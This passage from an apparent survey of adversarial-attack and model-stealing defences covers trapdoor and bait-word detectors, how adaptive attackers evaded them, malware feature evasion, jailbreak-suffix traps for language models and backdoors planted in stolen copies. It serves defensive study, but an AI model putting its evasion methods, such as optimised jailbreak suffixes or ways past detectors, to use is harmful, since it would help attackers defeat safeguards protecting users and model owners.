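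p(expected class) − the highest probability of any other class,

which is negative once the classifier makes a mistake. It starts with 25 slightly different latent vectors, keeps the best ones, combines and randomly changes them, and repeats this up to 250 times. It also keeps every number within the range seen in training, to avoid unrealistic images.

Maryam and colleagues started with 100 images per generator and task, and discarded those that the classifier already got wrong. Two people judged each result, and 364 people took part in total. Each cell in the table gives the number of images that caused an error, then how many of those were valid, then how many of the valid ones kept their label. The table shows results for the larger of two step sizes.

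| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizzas | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

On house numbers, the diffusion model caused the most errors but produced the fewest valid images and the fewest with the right label. On pizzas, the GAN caused the most errors and produced the most valid images, but the diffusion model produced the most with the right label. The diffusion model's advantage on CIFAR-10 is large by any count, though smaller than Maryam and colleagues claim. They write that it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN, but their own counts are 37 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN.

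They found no clear evidence that larger steps reduce validity or label preservation across all the generators. The diffusion model's house numbers are an exception. With the smaller step, 15 of the 66 images that caused errors were valid and kept their label, compared with 4 of 95 with the larger step.

Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a huge collection of pictures before Maryam and colleagues adapted it to each task, so the comparison isn't purely between types of generator. It took about 1.9 seconds to make a CIFAR-10 image, roughly 1,100 times as long as the GAN. The validity rates aren't comparable with Riccio and Tonella's, because Maryam and colleagues divide by all the images that caused errors, including those on which the judges disagreed, which makes their percentages lower.

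### Programs that still have to run

Some inputs can be checked for validity more mechanically. Song and colleagues mention DeepDGA, which generates domain names to get past a detector, and say that domain names have to satisfy fewer constraints than images. A domain name is valid, roughly, if someone can register it.

Malware has to meet many more conditions to be valid. A typical detector turns a program into a feature vector, a list of numbers that might include the file's size, the number of system functions it uses and whether it can encrypt files. A badly damaged program will not run, even if the detector can still label its feature vector.

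Suppose an attacker has ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Network inversion might produce a vector with 60 system functions instead of 20 and no encryption, which the detector would classify as harmless. That vector could be realistic, because many harmless programs have one like it. But ransomware that can't encrypt files is useless to the attacker, and the detector would be correct to classify it as harmless. This is the malware equivalent of a 5 that has turned into a 1. The search could also return a vector that no program has, such as one with 12.4 system functions, or one with no system functions but a call to the system's encryption function.

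Even if suitable programs exist, an attacker can't tell from the vector how to write one, so it is usually easier to edit the program and recalculate its features after each change. Additions are safer than deletions, because extra bytes at the end of a file, or a function that the program never calls, often have no effect on what the program does. But one edit can change several features, since added bytes also change the file's size. A program that checks its own file for alterations may also fail to start.

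The attacker then needs to count how many altered programs get past the detector, how many of those still run, and how many still do their job. Running the original and altered versions on an isolated computer and comparing their effects is a reasonable test, but not a conclusive one. Some malware stays inactive when it detects a test environment, so a broken version may look equivalent to a working one because neither does anything. No general procedure can decide whether two programs will always behave the same way, so a successful test shows only that the altered program worked under the conditions tested.

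## Weaknesses planted to expose attackers, from 2019

Unlike validity checks, training the classifier gives a defender some control over how attackers make their inputs, because attackers search for the weaknesses that training leaves behind. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, first circulated in 2019, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) used this control to plant trapdoors, weaknesses that lure an attacker's search and make the resulting inputs recognisable. A trapdoor is technically a backdoor, but the defender plants it and the attacker finds the trigger by accident.

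### Planting a trapdoor and recognising it

The defence has four steps:

1. Choose a trigger for each label to protect. To protect every label, Shan and colleagues used five small squares of random noise scattered over the image, usually at 10% opacity. A pixel with brightness 200 under a trigger value of 50 becomes 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185.
2. Add the trigger to training images from other classes, give them the protected label, and train on these wrongly labelled examples along with the clean ones.
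3. Run many images with the trigger through the trained model, record the activations in an inner layer (by default the one just before the softmax), and average them. The average is the trapdoor's signature.
4. When a new input receives the protected label, compare its activations with the signature and flag the input if they are too similar.

If F is the model, Δ the trigger, y an image's correct label and t the protected label, training minimises

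loss(y, F(x)) + λ · loss(t, F(x + Δ)).

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images, the second teaches it the trapdoor, and λ sets the balance.

The comparison in step 4 uses cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers u and v is u·v / (|u| |v|). It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the inner layer has only three units, and two images with the trigger give (0, 2, 4) and (0, 4, 4). The signature is then (0, 3, 4), which has length 5. A genuine image that gives (4, 3, 0) has a similarity of 9/25, or 0.36. An attacker's image that gives (1, 6, 8) has a similarity of 50/(5 × 10.05), or 0.995, even though its activations are about twice as large as the signature's. A threshold of 0.8 would separate the two images.

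The defender calculates the similarity for many clean images and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 5%, exceed it.

### Why a search takes the bait

The two-feature classifier shows why a trapdoor attracts attackers. Suppose it gets a third feature, c, which is 0 for every genuine input, and the defender trains the classifier so that c counts heavily towards red. The score becomes 2a − b + 10c, so genuine inputs score the same as before.

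An attacker wants to move the typical blue example, now (0, 2, 0), to the boundary with the smallest possible change. Without c, that change has a length of 2/√5, or about 0.89. With c, its length is 2/√105, or about 0.20, and almost all of it is an increase in c from 0 to 0.19. The defender can catch this attack by flagging any input with c above 0.1.

But an attacker who leaves c at 0 can still reach the boundary by the old route, a change of 0.89, without setting off the alarm. The trapdoor works only if the attacker doesn't know about it or can't make a change that large.

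In a deep network, the attacker's program follows the gradient towards inputs with a low loss for the chosen label. The trigger works on nearly every image, so it should create a large dip in the loss close to wherever the search starts. Shan and colleagues tested whether searches end up in that dip. On a traffic-sign model with a trapdoor, the attackers' images were clearly more similar to the signature than genuine images were, while on a model without a trapdoor there was no clear difference.

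### What the theorems establish

Shan and colleagues also prove two theorems. They call a trapdoor μ-effective if adding the trigger to any input from another class produces the protected label with probability at least 1 − μ. The first theorem covers attacks that alter an image so that its activations have a cosine similarity close to 1 with those of the original image plus the trigger. If the trapdoor is μ-effective, such an attack also succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ.

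The second theorem covers the case where the attacker's images and the images the defender used to plant the trapdoor come from different distributions. If no event's probability differs by more than ρ between the two distributions, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ). For example, this bound is 95% when μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.02.

Both theorems show that an attack resembling the trapdoor will work. Detection depends on the converse, that an attack that works will resemble the trapdoor, which the theorems don't imply. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved attackers will always follow the trapdoor, and rely on experiments instead.

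The proof also has a smaller gap. It treats activations with a high cosine similarity as nearly equal, but (0, 3, 4) and (0, 6, 8) have a similarity of 1 and are far apart. This probably matters little in practice, since doubling all the activations usually doesn't change the predicted class.

### Detection when the attacker doesn't know

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks that alter genuine images. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, and PGD takes many small ones. CW and Elastic Net look for the smallest change that fools the model. BPDA approximates gradients that a defence has hidden, and SPSA works without gradients. The table shows the share of attacks detected when every label had a trapdoor and the false-alarm rate was 5%. The last column gives the model's accuracy on clean images without and with trapdoors.

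| Dataset | CW | Elastic Net | PGD | BPDA | SPSA | FGSM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.1% | 99.2% → 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | 95.6% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 97.3% → 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 97.3% | 87.3% → 86.9% |
| Faces | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 94.8% | 99.4% → 98.8% |

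Trapdoors reduce accuracy only slightly, even in the face model, which had 1,283 of them. False alarms are a bigger problem. A service that received 100,000 genuine images and 100 attacks would flag about 5,000 genuine images and 97 attacks, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. When the false-alarm rate was lowered to 2%, the trapdoors still caught at least 88.3% of attacks.

Trapdoors were, if anything, better at catching attacks that aimed for higher confidence. When Shan and colleagues raised the confidence setting of the CW attack, trapdoors caught 97% to 100% of attacks, while LID, a rival detector, caught fewer than 2%. This fits their explanation, because a search that pushes harder towards a label should follow the planted shortcut further.

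An attacker who suspects a trapdoor might try to train it away in a private copy of the model and attack the copy. Images made this way got past the detector but fooled the original model at most 6.7% of the time. Even images made on the model before the trapdoor was added succeeded at most 3% of the time. Copying the model by querying it, as Papernot and colleagues did, didn't help either, because the substitute learned the trapdoor too, and the detector caught more than 95% of the attacks made on the substitute.

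These tests show that trapdoors withstand several indirect ways of avoiding them, but not whether they withstand someone searching the protected model itself for a way around the trapdoor.

### The dispute over attackers who know

Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, offered to test this after a conference had accepted the paper. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reports the results. With the same limits on how much an image could change, he reduced the detection rate to 0% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUROC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks. Against Carlini's attack it was 0.02, below the 0.5 that guessing gives.

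An AUROC of 0.02 means the altered images nearly always looked less like the trapdoor than genuine images did. Also flagging inputs that are too unlike the trapdoor would help little, since an attacker who knew about the new rule could aim for a similarity between the two extremes.

Carlini took about two and a half hours from first reading the code to the final break. The defence failed even though its signature was kept secret. A trapdoor that attracts ordinary attacks also lets an attentive attacker find out roughly where it is.

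Shan and colleagues accepted the result, described the attacks in their final version and added two countermeasures. One computes the signature from a random subset of neurons, spread over several layers, which the defender can change at any time. The other plants several trapdoors per label. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the trapdoor's exact details succeeded almost 90% of the time against the original defence. Using only 5% of the neurons reduced this to about 40%, while extra trapdoors made little difference. Against an attacker who had to estimate the signature, the two measures together reduced the success rate to below 40%.

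They call these results preliminary. Even a 40% success rate is high if an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance, an attacker would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The defender could block anyone who set off an alarm, but with a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest user who sent 20 images would have about a 64% chance of being blocked.

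Carlini says that the changes mitigate his attack, but he didn't test the revised defence and left open whether a stronger attack could evade it. The next year, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), including Carlini, reported in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that one could. By their description, the defence they evaluated included the random choice of neurons. On CIFAR-10, all their attacks succeeded at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with the 2% success rate originally reported for the same limit on changes to an image. According to their results table, 92% to 93% of attacks succeeded even when the detector was strict enough to reject half of all genuine images. They sent their images to the original researchers, who confirmed that the images evaded the detector.

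Bryniarski and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the detector, whereas Shan and colleagues assumed that the defender could keep it private. The 2021 result therefore doesn't fully settle how well the defence would work if the defender kept switching between secret sets of neurons. But the original defence also relied on a secret signature, and breaking it turned out not to require knowing that signature.

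A high detection rate against standard attacks is little evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who knows how it works. Bryniarski and colleagues evaded three other published detectors in the same study, so trapdoors weren't unusually weak. Shan and colleagues themselves reached a similar conclusion, writing that papers on defences should include more rigorous attacks tailored to the defence. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the claim that trapdoors accurately detect state-of-the-art attacks.

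### A watermark that attackers reproduce

*HoneyModels* (Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) looks for the planted pattern in the input itself instead of in an inner layer. A secret key determines which pixels to alter and by how much. The defender adds this pattern, called a watermark, to some of the training images and changes their labels at random to other classes. The model learns to associate the watermark with a change of label, so an attacker who follows its gradients should change the same pixels in the same way.

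The detector is a logistic regression that uses only the pixels specified in the key. The defender trains it on genuine images and images from known attacks before deploying it. In the main experiment, the watermark covered 10% of the pixels, or about 78 in an MNIST digit, and appeared in 30% of the training images.

Abdou and colleagues say that their method reveals 69.5% of adversaries, but in their results table this figure is the detector's overall accuracy on MNIST. The detector caught 54.0% of the altered digits and wrongly flagged 14.1% of the genuine ones. With equal numbers of each, that gives an accuracy of about 70%. On CIFAR-10, it caught 50.5% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 37.8% of the genuine ones, for an accuracy of 56.3%, slightly better than guessing.

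Accuracy depended heavily on the attack. On MNIST, it was 97.5% against PGD but 45.0% against CW. Abdou and colleagues explain that PGD spreads changes over the whole image and so reproduces more of the watermark, while CW keeps the total change small. But a detector could also catch PGD just by picking up noise in the pixels it examines. Testing the detector on attacks against a model with no watermark would have shown how much the watermark contributed.

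The attacker in this design may know the weights and the training data but not the key. Abdou and colleagues appeal to a principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything except its key is public. To check whether an attacker could discover the watermark, they compared sets of 50 altered images from a watermarked model and an ordinary one, using a statistical measure of how much two sets differ. The sets were mostly hard to tell apart by this measure. The test doesn't support their conclusion that an attacker can't deduce the watermark, because it tried only one general-purpose measure, and an attacker could look specifically for pixels that keep changing in the same way.

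### Bait words for text classifiers

Attackers can often reuse a short phrase, called a universal trigger, that makes a text classifier return their chosen label when added to almost any text. For example, adding "zoning zoombie" to the start of "this movie is awesome" changed a classifier's answer from positive to negative. On one collection of film reviews, two-word triggers reduced a classifier's accuracy to below 2%.

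Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, protect a classifier from these triggers by planting bait words. To protect the label "positive", the defender might add "queen gambit" to negative reviews, label them "positive" and train the classifier on them together with the original reviews. A second network then learns to recognise the bait from the output of the classifier's last layer. A simpler check for the exact words could miss an attack, because the attacker's search may settle on similar words.

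"Awful" would be poor bait for the label "positive", because the classifier would have to unlearn what the word normally indicates. DARCY therefore trains the classifier briefly and tests candidate words to find those that move texts furthest from their true classes. It also chooses words for each label that are close to each other in meaning and far from those for other labels, so that they interfere less.

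Against attackers who didn't know about the bait, DARCY's AUROC was 99% in most cases, and its false alarm rate averaged below 1%. Le and colleagues then tested attackers who ignored the 20 most promising words at each step of the search. The table shows how much it helped to plant five bait words per label instead of one. It also gives F1, which measures how well the classifier does its ordinary job, without bait and with five bait words per label.

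| Task | Model | Caught, one word | Caught, five words | False alarms, five words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | RNN | 50.4% | 87.6% | 2.9% | 75.2 → 78.1 |
| Film reviews (MR) | BERT | 50.7% | 85.3% | 4.0% | 84.7 → 84.3 |
| Subjective or objective | RNN | 43.9% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 89.4 → 88.9 |
| Subjective or objective | BERT | 41.0% | 100% | 6.2% | 96.1 → 96.1 |
| Sentiment (SST) | RNN | 39.6% | 89.4% | 3.2% | 79.0 → 83.3 |
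| Sentiment (SST) | BERT | 1.6% | 89.4% | 1.6% | 93.6 → 94.1 |
| News topics | RNN | 88.4% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 90.9 → 89.7 |
| News topics | BERT | 40.7% | 94.0% | 0.1% | 93.1 → 93.3 |

The 88.4% for news topics with one word is misleading, because that detector also flagged 80.4% of genuine articles.

More bait also helped against an attacker who knew that bait existed and built an imitation of the detector to practise on. The detection rate fell almost to zero with one word per label but was above 98% with ten or more. In contrast, planting several image trapdoors per label did little against an informed attacker.

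Le and colleagues found that an attacker who could include the real detector in the search greatly reduced detection, regardless of the number of bait words. They report this as a limit of honeypot defences in general. Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, confirmed it with a new attack that uses the detector's outputs. On the MR film reviews, DARCY caught 100% of ordinary universal triggers against an RNN but 36.1% of the new ones. For a convolutional network, the rates were 99.5% and 1.7%.

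Triggers designed to evade the detector were less effective against the RNN, leaving its accuracy at 24.5%, whereas the ordinary triggers reduced it to zero. The evasive triggers still reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 0.7%.

### Who has to believe the bait

None of these baits would persuade a person, but they don't need to, because the attacker's program responds only to the loss. Shan and colleagues used faint squares of noise, and "queen gambit" has no particular meaning at the start of a film review. A bait has to lower the loss more easily than the alternatives do and stay within the attacker's limits on how much an input may change. A search for a fooling image would probably find the same bait, since it follows similar gradients, although the six attacks in the original tests all started from genuine images.

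Trapdoors need a different design to catch attacks that also check whether an image looks realistic. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct what the training examples of a class look like, such as the face of one person in a face-recognition system. They usually search among the pictures that an image generator can produce, using a discriminator trained on public photographs to steer the search away from unnatural ones. In *Trap-MID*, Liu and Chen (2024) found that the original trapdoors didn't protect against these attacks.

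They therefore made the trigger look natural to a network. The trigger is a faint pattern blended over the whole picture. The pattern starts as random noise, and training adjusts it so that a discriminator can't easily tell which pictures contain it, while the classifier still links it to the protected person. If the defense works, the attack recovers a stranger's face with the pattern on it.

Liu and Chen measure the trapdoor's effectiveness, δ, by how much more informative the classifier finds the trigger than a genuine picture of the person. They measure unnaturalness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ordinary pictures and pictures with the trigger, which is at most ε. They prove that

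average log p(picture with trigger | person) ≥ average log p(genuine picture | person) + δ − ε,

where p is the probability implied by the classifier. If δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, the average on the left is at least 0.3 higher, so pictures with the trigger are typically at least 1.35 times as probable as genuine ones. If the trigger is equally effective but much less natural, with an ε of 2, the bound allows them to be less probable. As Liu and Chen say, a high bound makes it more likely that an attack will recover the trigger, but doesn't guarantee it. In their own tests on a set of celebrity photographs, they report better protection than existing defences gave.

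For language models, the bait can again be nonsense. In one kind of jailbreak, an attacker takes a request the model should refuse and searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to the end. The string doesn't have to mean anything, and with a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the model to steer this search towards strings containing certain trap tokens.

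The training uses pairs of strings, one random and one with trap tokens substituted in. The attacker tries to reduce a loss L, which is low when the model is likely to give the harmful answer. One part of the training makes L lower for the trap string than for the random one, by a set margin, so that the attacker's search selects the trap string. Another part raises L for the trap string, so that it doesn't produce the harmful answer. To satisfy both, training also has to raise L for the random strings. Some of the protection may therefore come from making the model harder to attack in general, rather than from the trap.

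Du and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less than 0.01% of the time on average, and that they could trace 87.9% of them using the trap's fingerprints. They say the defence still works when the attacker knows the trap tokens. These results come from the developers' own tests. Both Shan and colleagues and Le and colleagues had also reported good results against partly informed attackers, but others later evaded their defences.

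Bait has to be convincing when the attacker reads it. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a defence against people who try to jailbreak a chatbot over several messages. The defence keeps up a plausible conversation that gives them nothing useful. A random string of trap tokens would reveal the trap at once, so each reply has to look like progress to an attacker checking whether the attack is working.

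## Misleading answers and honeypots against model copying, from 2019

Trapdoors and bait words catch people who search a model for mistakes. Someone copying a model needs only its answers, so the owner can best interfere by altering them. From 2019, researchers developed ways to alter answers, either to spoil the copy or to plant something in it that the owner can recognise later.

Giving misleading answers to a model thief is data poisoning with the roles reversed, since the thief chooses the inputs and the owner chooses the labels. But the owner also has honest customers who want correct answers, and often can't tell their queries from the thief's.

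### Turning the copy's training the wrong way

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020), in *Prediction Poisoning*, alter the probabilities that a model returns. If f(x) is the true list of probabilities for a query x, the owner returns

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · η,

where η is another list of probabilities and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much it counts. Training moves the copy's weights along a gradient that depends on the answer. The owner chooses η to turn this gradient as far as possible from the one that the true answer would produce.

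The two-feature classifier gives the typical red example, (1, 0), an 88% probability of being red. Suppose a thief's unfinished copy gives it 60%. A training step of size 1 adds (y′ − 0.6) times the input to the copy's weights, so the true answer would raise the first weight by 0.28. If η puts all the probability on blue and α is 0.35, the owner returns 57% and the step lowers the weight by 0.03. Red is still the more likely colour in the returned answer, so a customer who only wants the colour gets the same result.

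However, the owner can't see the copy and has to calculate the gradients on a stand-in. If the real copy gave red 30% instead of 60%, the altered answer would still move it in the right direction. A thief can also ignore the percentages and train on the correct label, "red". To change the label, the owner would need an α above 0.43, and honest customers would then get the wrong colour too. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) notes that defences of this kind don't stop label-only thieves if they keep the top label, while stronger alterations reduce accuracy for honest users.

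Orekondy and colleagues report that their defence multiplied the error rate of the thief's copy by up to 85, with minimal impact on honest users. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the copy of the unprotected model was wrong at most 1.2% of the time, and the 85-fold figure must come from an easy task.

In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect when the defence could move at most half of the probability between classes. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered the accuracy of a copy trained on probabilities from 87.4% to 78.1%. The accuracy of a copy trained only on labels fell from 84.7% to 84.1%, which suggests that the defence seldom changed the label. The protected model's own accuracy fell from 94.9% to 94.6%.

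### Misleading only the unusual queries

In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) try to spare honest users by altering answers only to suspicious queries. If the model's confidence (its top probability) is below a threshold, the owner treats the query as an outlier and returns a misleading answer. Other queries get the true answer.

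Two pieces of training support this rule. The owner trains the main model with outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, so that unfamiliar images get low probabilities. The owner also trains a second network to supply the false answers, by minimising

−log(1 − q)

on genuine images, where q is the probability that this network gives to the correct class. The loss is 2.3 when q is 0.9 but only 0.1 when q is 0.1, so the network learns to avoid the right answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi use a separate network because a distorted version of the true answer remains correlated with it and still gives the thief information. Near the threshold, the service switches gradually from one network to the other.

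To check that thieves' queries look unusual, they examined a CIFAR-10 model. It gave most genuine test images a high top probability, and gave a lower one to most photographs from CIFAR-100 and most synthetic queries made with Papernot and colleagues' method.

They report that the defence reduced copies' accuracy by up to 40% and honest users' accuracy by less than 0.5%. On a task with 17 kinds of flower, the copy reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning, with the protected model about 91% accurate in both cases. The loss for honest users is probably small partly because the model would often have been wrong about the inputs it was unsure of. The loss grows as the threshold rises. In tests in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 91.56% to 91.23%, 89.10% and then 85.14% as the defence became stricter.

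With the two-feature classifier, this rule would give a misleading answer for the halfway point (0.5, 1), which could be a genuine difficult case, but a true answer for the distant point (10, 0). Outlier exposure should reduce such mistakes, but images altered like those of Sehwag and colleagues might still get true answers, and so might the confidently classified images that the extraction method IDEAL sends.

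A thief with suitable real data can copy a model without sending unusual queries. Cheng and colleagues argue that most defences against copying assume unusual queries, and that this assumption is becoming unsafe because large models train on varied public data that a thief may also have. If a filter gives misleading answers to 5% of honest queries, and the thief's queries come from a similar source, it will also mislead the thief about 5% of the time. About 95% of the answers in the thief's training set will then be true. A stricter filter would mislead honest customers as often as the thief.

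### Protecting every answer

Cheng and colleagues therefore treat all queries alike. They replace the original model, f, with a new one, d, that should give similar answers but be harder to copy. If s is a simulated copy and L measures disagreement, the training problem is

min over d, max over s, of [average of L(f(x), d(x)) over genuine inputs − λ · average of L(s(x), d(x)) over altered inputs].

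The first average keeps d close to the original. The second measures the disagreement between s and d, which training s reduces and training d increases again. λ sets the weight of this second average. The altered inputs, which stand in for the thief's queries, are training images that the owner has cropped, flipped, distorted or recoloured. The owner trains three networks with different designs in this way and returns the average of their probabilities.

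The table shows the accuracy of copies of the unprotected and protected models.

| Thief's queries | CIFAR-10, unprotected | CIFAR-10, protected | CIFAR-100, unprotected | CIFAR-100, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images, probabilities returned | 87.4% | 40.7% | 58.7% | 15.3% |
| Generated images, labels only | 84.7% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| Real images similar to the training data | 85.4% | 54.9% | 53.0% | 28.8% |

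The last row is the most relevant to the assumption that Cheng and colleagues wanted to drop, and it shows a large improvement. Some of this probably comes simply from averaging different networks, since an earlier ensemble defence reduced the CIFAR-10 copy to 68.5%.

Attackers can still copy a protected model effectively using only its labels. On CIFAR-100, the label-only attack on the protected model produced a copy with 55.8% accuracy using 10 million queries, while the other synthetic attack needed 200 million queries to reach 58.7% on the unprotected model.

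Honest users lose no accuracy. The protected CIFAR-10 model reached 95.5%, slightly more than the original's 94.9%, because averaging several networks tends to reduce errors. But the owner has to run three networks for every query.

Cheng and colleagues also support the design with a theorem. A copy's average loss on real inputs differs from its average loss on synthetic queries by at most c · W, where W is the distance between the two distributions and c depends on how quickly the models and the loss can change. They argue that increasing W makes copying harder, but the theorem doesn't show this, because the difference need not grow when its upper limit does. The experiments are better evidence, although Cheng and colleagues leave thieves who adapt to the defence for future work.

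### A backdoor for whoever trains on the answers

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to recognise the copy. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the copy fairly accurate but plants a backdoor in it. Unlike a trapdoor, this backdoor passes to the copy through the original model's answers.

The thief supplies the images, so the owner can't add a trigger to them. Wang and colleagues instead use a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that moves almost any image towards a chosen class. Different networks are often vulnerable to the same pattern, so the owner can find one using an imitation of the thief's copy, then adjust its model's answers so that real copies become sensitive to it.

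They keep the protected network's inner layers and replace only its last layer with a "honeypot layer", H(x) = W · features(x) + b. They then repeat three steps 30 times:

1. Query H with pictures from a set of 5,000 web images and train a small shadow model on the answers, as a thief would.
2. Search for a trigger δ, a small square pattern, that makes the shadow model return the target class.
3. Adjust H to minimise the average of L(H(x), F(x)) + L(H(x + δ), target), where F is the original model.

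The first loss in step 3 keeps H's answers close to the original ones, and the second links the trigger to the target class.

Wang and colleagues tested five extraction attacks, each with 30,000 queries from ImageNet. The table gives the results for KnockoffNets, which uses probabilities, and for the label-only attack from *Black-Box Dissector*. "Trigger works" is the share of images that the copy assigned to the target class after the trigger was added.

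| Task | KnockoffNets copy, without → with defence | Trigger works | Label-only copy, without → with defence | Trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% → 82.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% → 75.0% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.7% → 50.6% | 85.7% | 40.0% → 38.8% | 80.1% |
| Birds (CUBS200) | 61.3% → 60.0% | 78.3% | 33.0% → 30.5% | 92.4% |
| Objects (Caltech256) | 73.3% → 69.0% | 79.1% | 50.5% → 48.0% | 79.0% |

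Across all five attacks, the trigger worked between 57.0% and 92.4% of the time. The highest rate was for a bird classifier that was right only 30.5% of the time, so few people would want to steal it. The defence hardly reduces the value of a good copy until someone uses the trigger.

To check a suspect model, the owner adds the trigger to images from other classes and counts how many get the target label. Wang and colleagues suggest treating a rate above, say, 10% as evidence of copying. Copies of unprotected models stayed at about 2% or below. On CIFAR-10, triggers larger than 6 by 6 pixels also began to work on the original, unprotected model. Such triggers would be poor evidence because they might also work on an innocent competitor's model.

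The owner could also use the trigger to make the copy fail in public. This might deter thieves, but the thief's customers, who may not know the model is a copy, would also have the backdoor, and anyone who discovered the trigger could use it.

Honest users are not supposed to notice these defenses, but Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, found that applying HoneypotNet to a language model slightly reduced its accuracy on honest queries, by about 1.5%.

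The backdoor survived when the thief used a different network design, and the trigger worked 51.7% to 97.2% of the time. It also survived a standard backdoor detector and a method that removes suspicious neurons using up to 1,000 clean images. Both are general-purpose tools, and a thief who knew about HoneypotNet could search specifically for a small square that changes most labels, much as Carlini designed an attack for trapdoors.

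### An ownership mark without retraining

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Honeytrace*, plant an ownership mark without training anything, so an owner can add, change or remove it after releasing the model. The marks are composites spliced together from ordinary images, which the owner wants copies to assign to a target class. For each query x, the service calculates how close its features are to those of the marks:

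s = d − average squared distance between the features of x and those of each mark,

with s cut off at 0 and 1. The constant d decides how similar a query must be before it counts. The service then returns

(1 − s^α) · original scores + s^α · reference scores,

where the reference scores are typical of the target class and α is greater than 1. If α is 2, a query with a similarity of 0.3 gets 9% of its scores from the target class, while one with a similarity of 0.9 gets 81%. To protect honest users, the service squares s first when the model is at least 95% confident. In the first case, this reduces the share from 9% to under 1%.

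The copy can learn to respond to a mark even if the thief never sends a marked image. The closer a query is to a mark, the more the answers lean towards the target class, and a copy that learns this trend will usually extend it to the mark itself.

For thieves who see only labels, the service also switches answers to the target class with probability s^β, where β is greater than 1. Xu and colleagues argue that a single label can't carry extra information about the mark, so it has to be spread over many labels. Some earlier marks still work against label-only thieves, although this theory suggests they should fail. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, an earlier method called MEA-Defender produced a mark that worked 97.6% of the time in a label-only copy of a bird classifier, and HoneypotNet's trigger also worked in label-only copies.

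The results are more convincing against thieves who try to clean up the answers. In the "smoothing" attack, the thief sends several altered versions of each image and averages the answers. On CIFAR-10, Neural Honeytrace's mark still worked 68.8% of the time under this attack, while the marks from four earlier methods worked at most 15.6% of the time. Neural Honeytrace's lowest rate in ten tests on CIFAR-10 was 36.6%. Its lowest rate on the bird classifier was 25.6%, against an attack that estimates the true answer from nearby queries. All of these attacks came from earlier work.

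A mark that works 25.6% of the time can be enough to prove ownership. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, a one in 10,000 chance of a false accusation and a 1% chance of missing a copy require about 77.3/w² queries, where w is that rate. This gives about 1,180 queries, although their summary lists 590. They appear to have halved the figures for all the methods, so their comparison still holds. In the worst case, Neural Honeytrace needs about 2% as many queries as the best earlier method.

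On CIFAR-10, the protected model was 91.4% accurate, slightly better than with any of the earlier marks, and an ordinary KnockoffNets copy reached 83.2%. On birds, the protected model was 80.1% accurate, about two points lower than with most earlier marks, but the copy reached only 42.6% instead of about 74%. The thief could raise this to 54.5% by estimating the true answers. Honest users may also notice the random switching, because the same image could get different labels on different days unless the service stores its answers.

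The mark was weaker when the thief's queries resembled the model's training data. With images from another dataset, it worked 58.6% of the time on average across the CIFAR-10 tests. When the thief used the model's own training images, the rate fell to 29.2%, and the copies' average accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.6%.

### Leading a language model's copier astray

Dai and Dong use the idea of a honeypot against people who copy a language model's specialist knowledge. In the typical attack they consider, the attacker's program extracts names and technical terms from each answer, then queries the model about those on which the copy is least certain. Their defence, Knowledge Trap, adds terms to the model's answers to lead the program towards useless topics.

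The honeypot consists of real questions with true answers that a person could check, such as facts about obsolete medical theories. The questions have to look relevant to the attacker's program but be of little help on the tasks for which someone would want the copy. Unlike most baits in classifiers, they are made without inverting a network or searching for an input with a strange label.

Dai and Dong first had a language model propose such topics. They trained a test model on them and discarded any topic that improved its benchmark results by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept 1,500 topics in each field and linked each one to three others, with no links leading back to useful material. The defence then works as follows:

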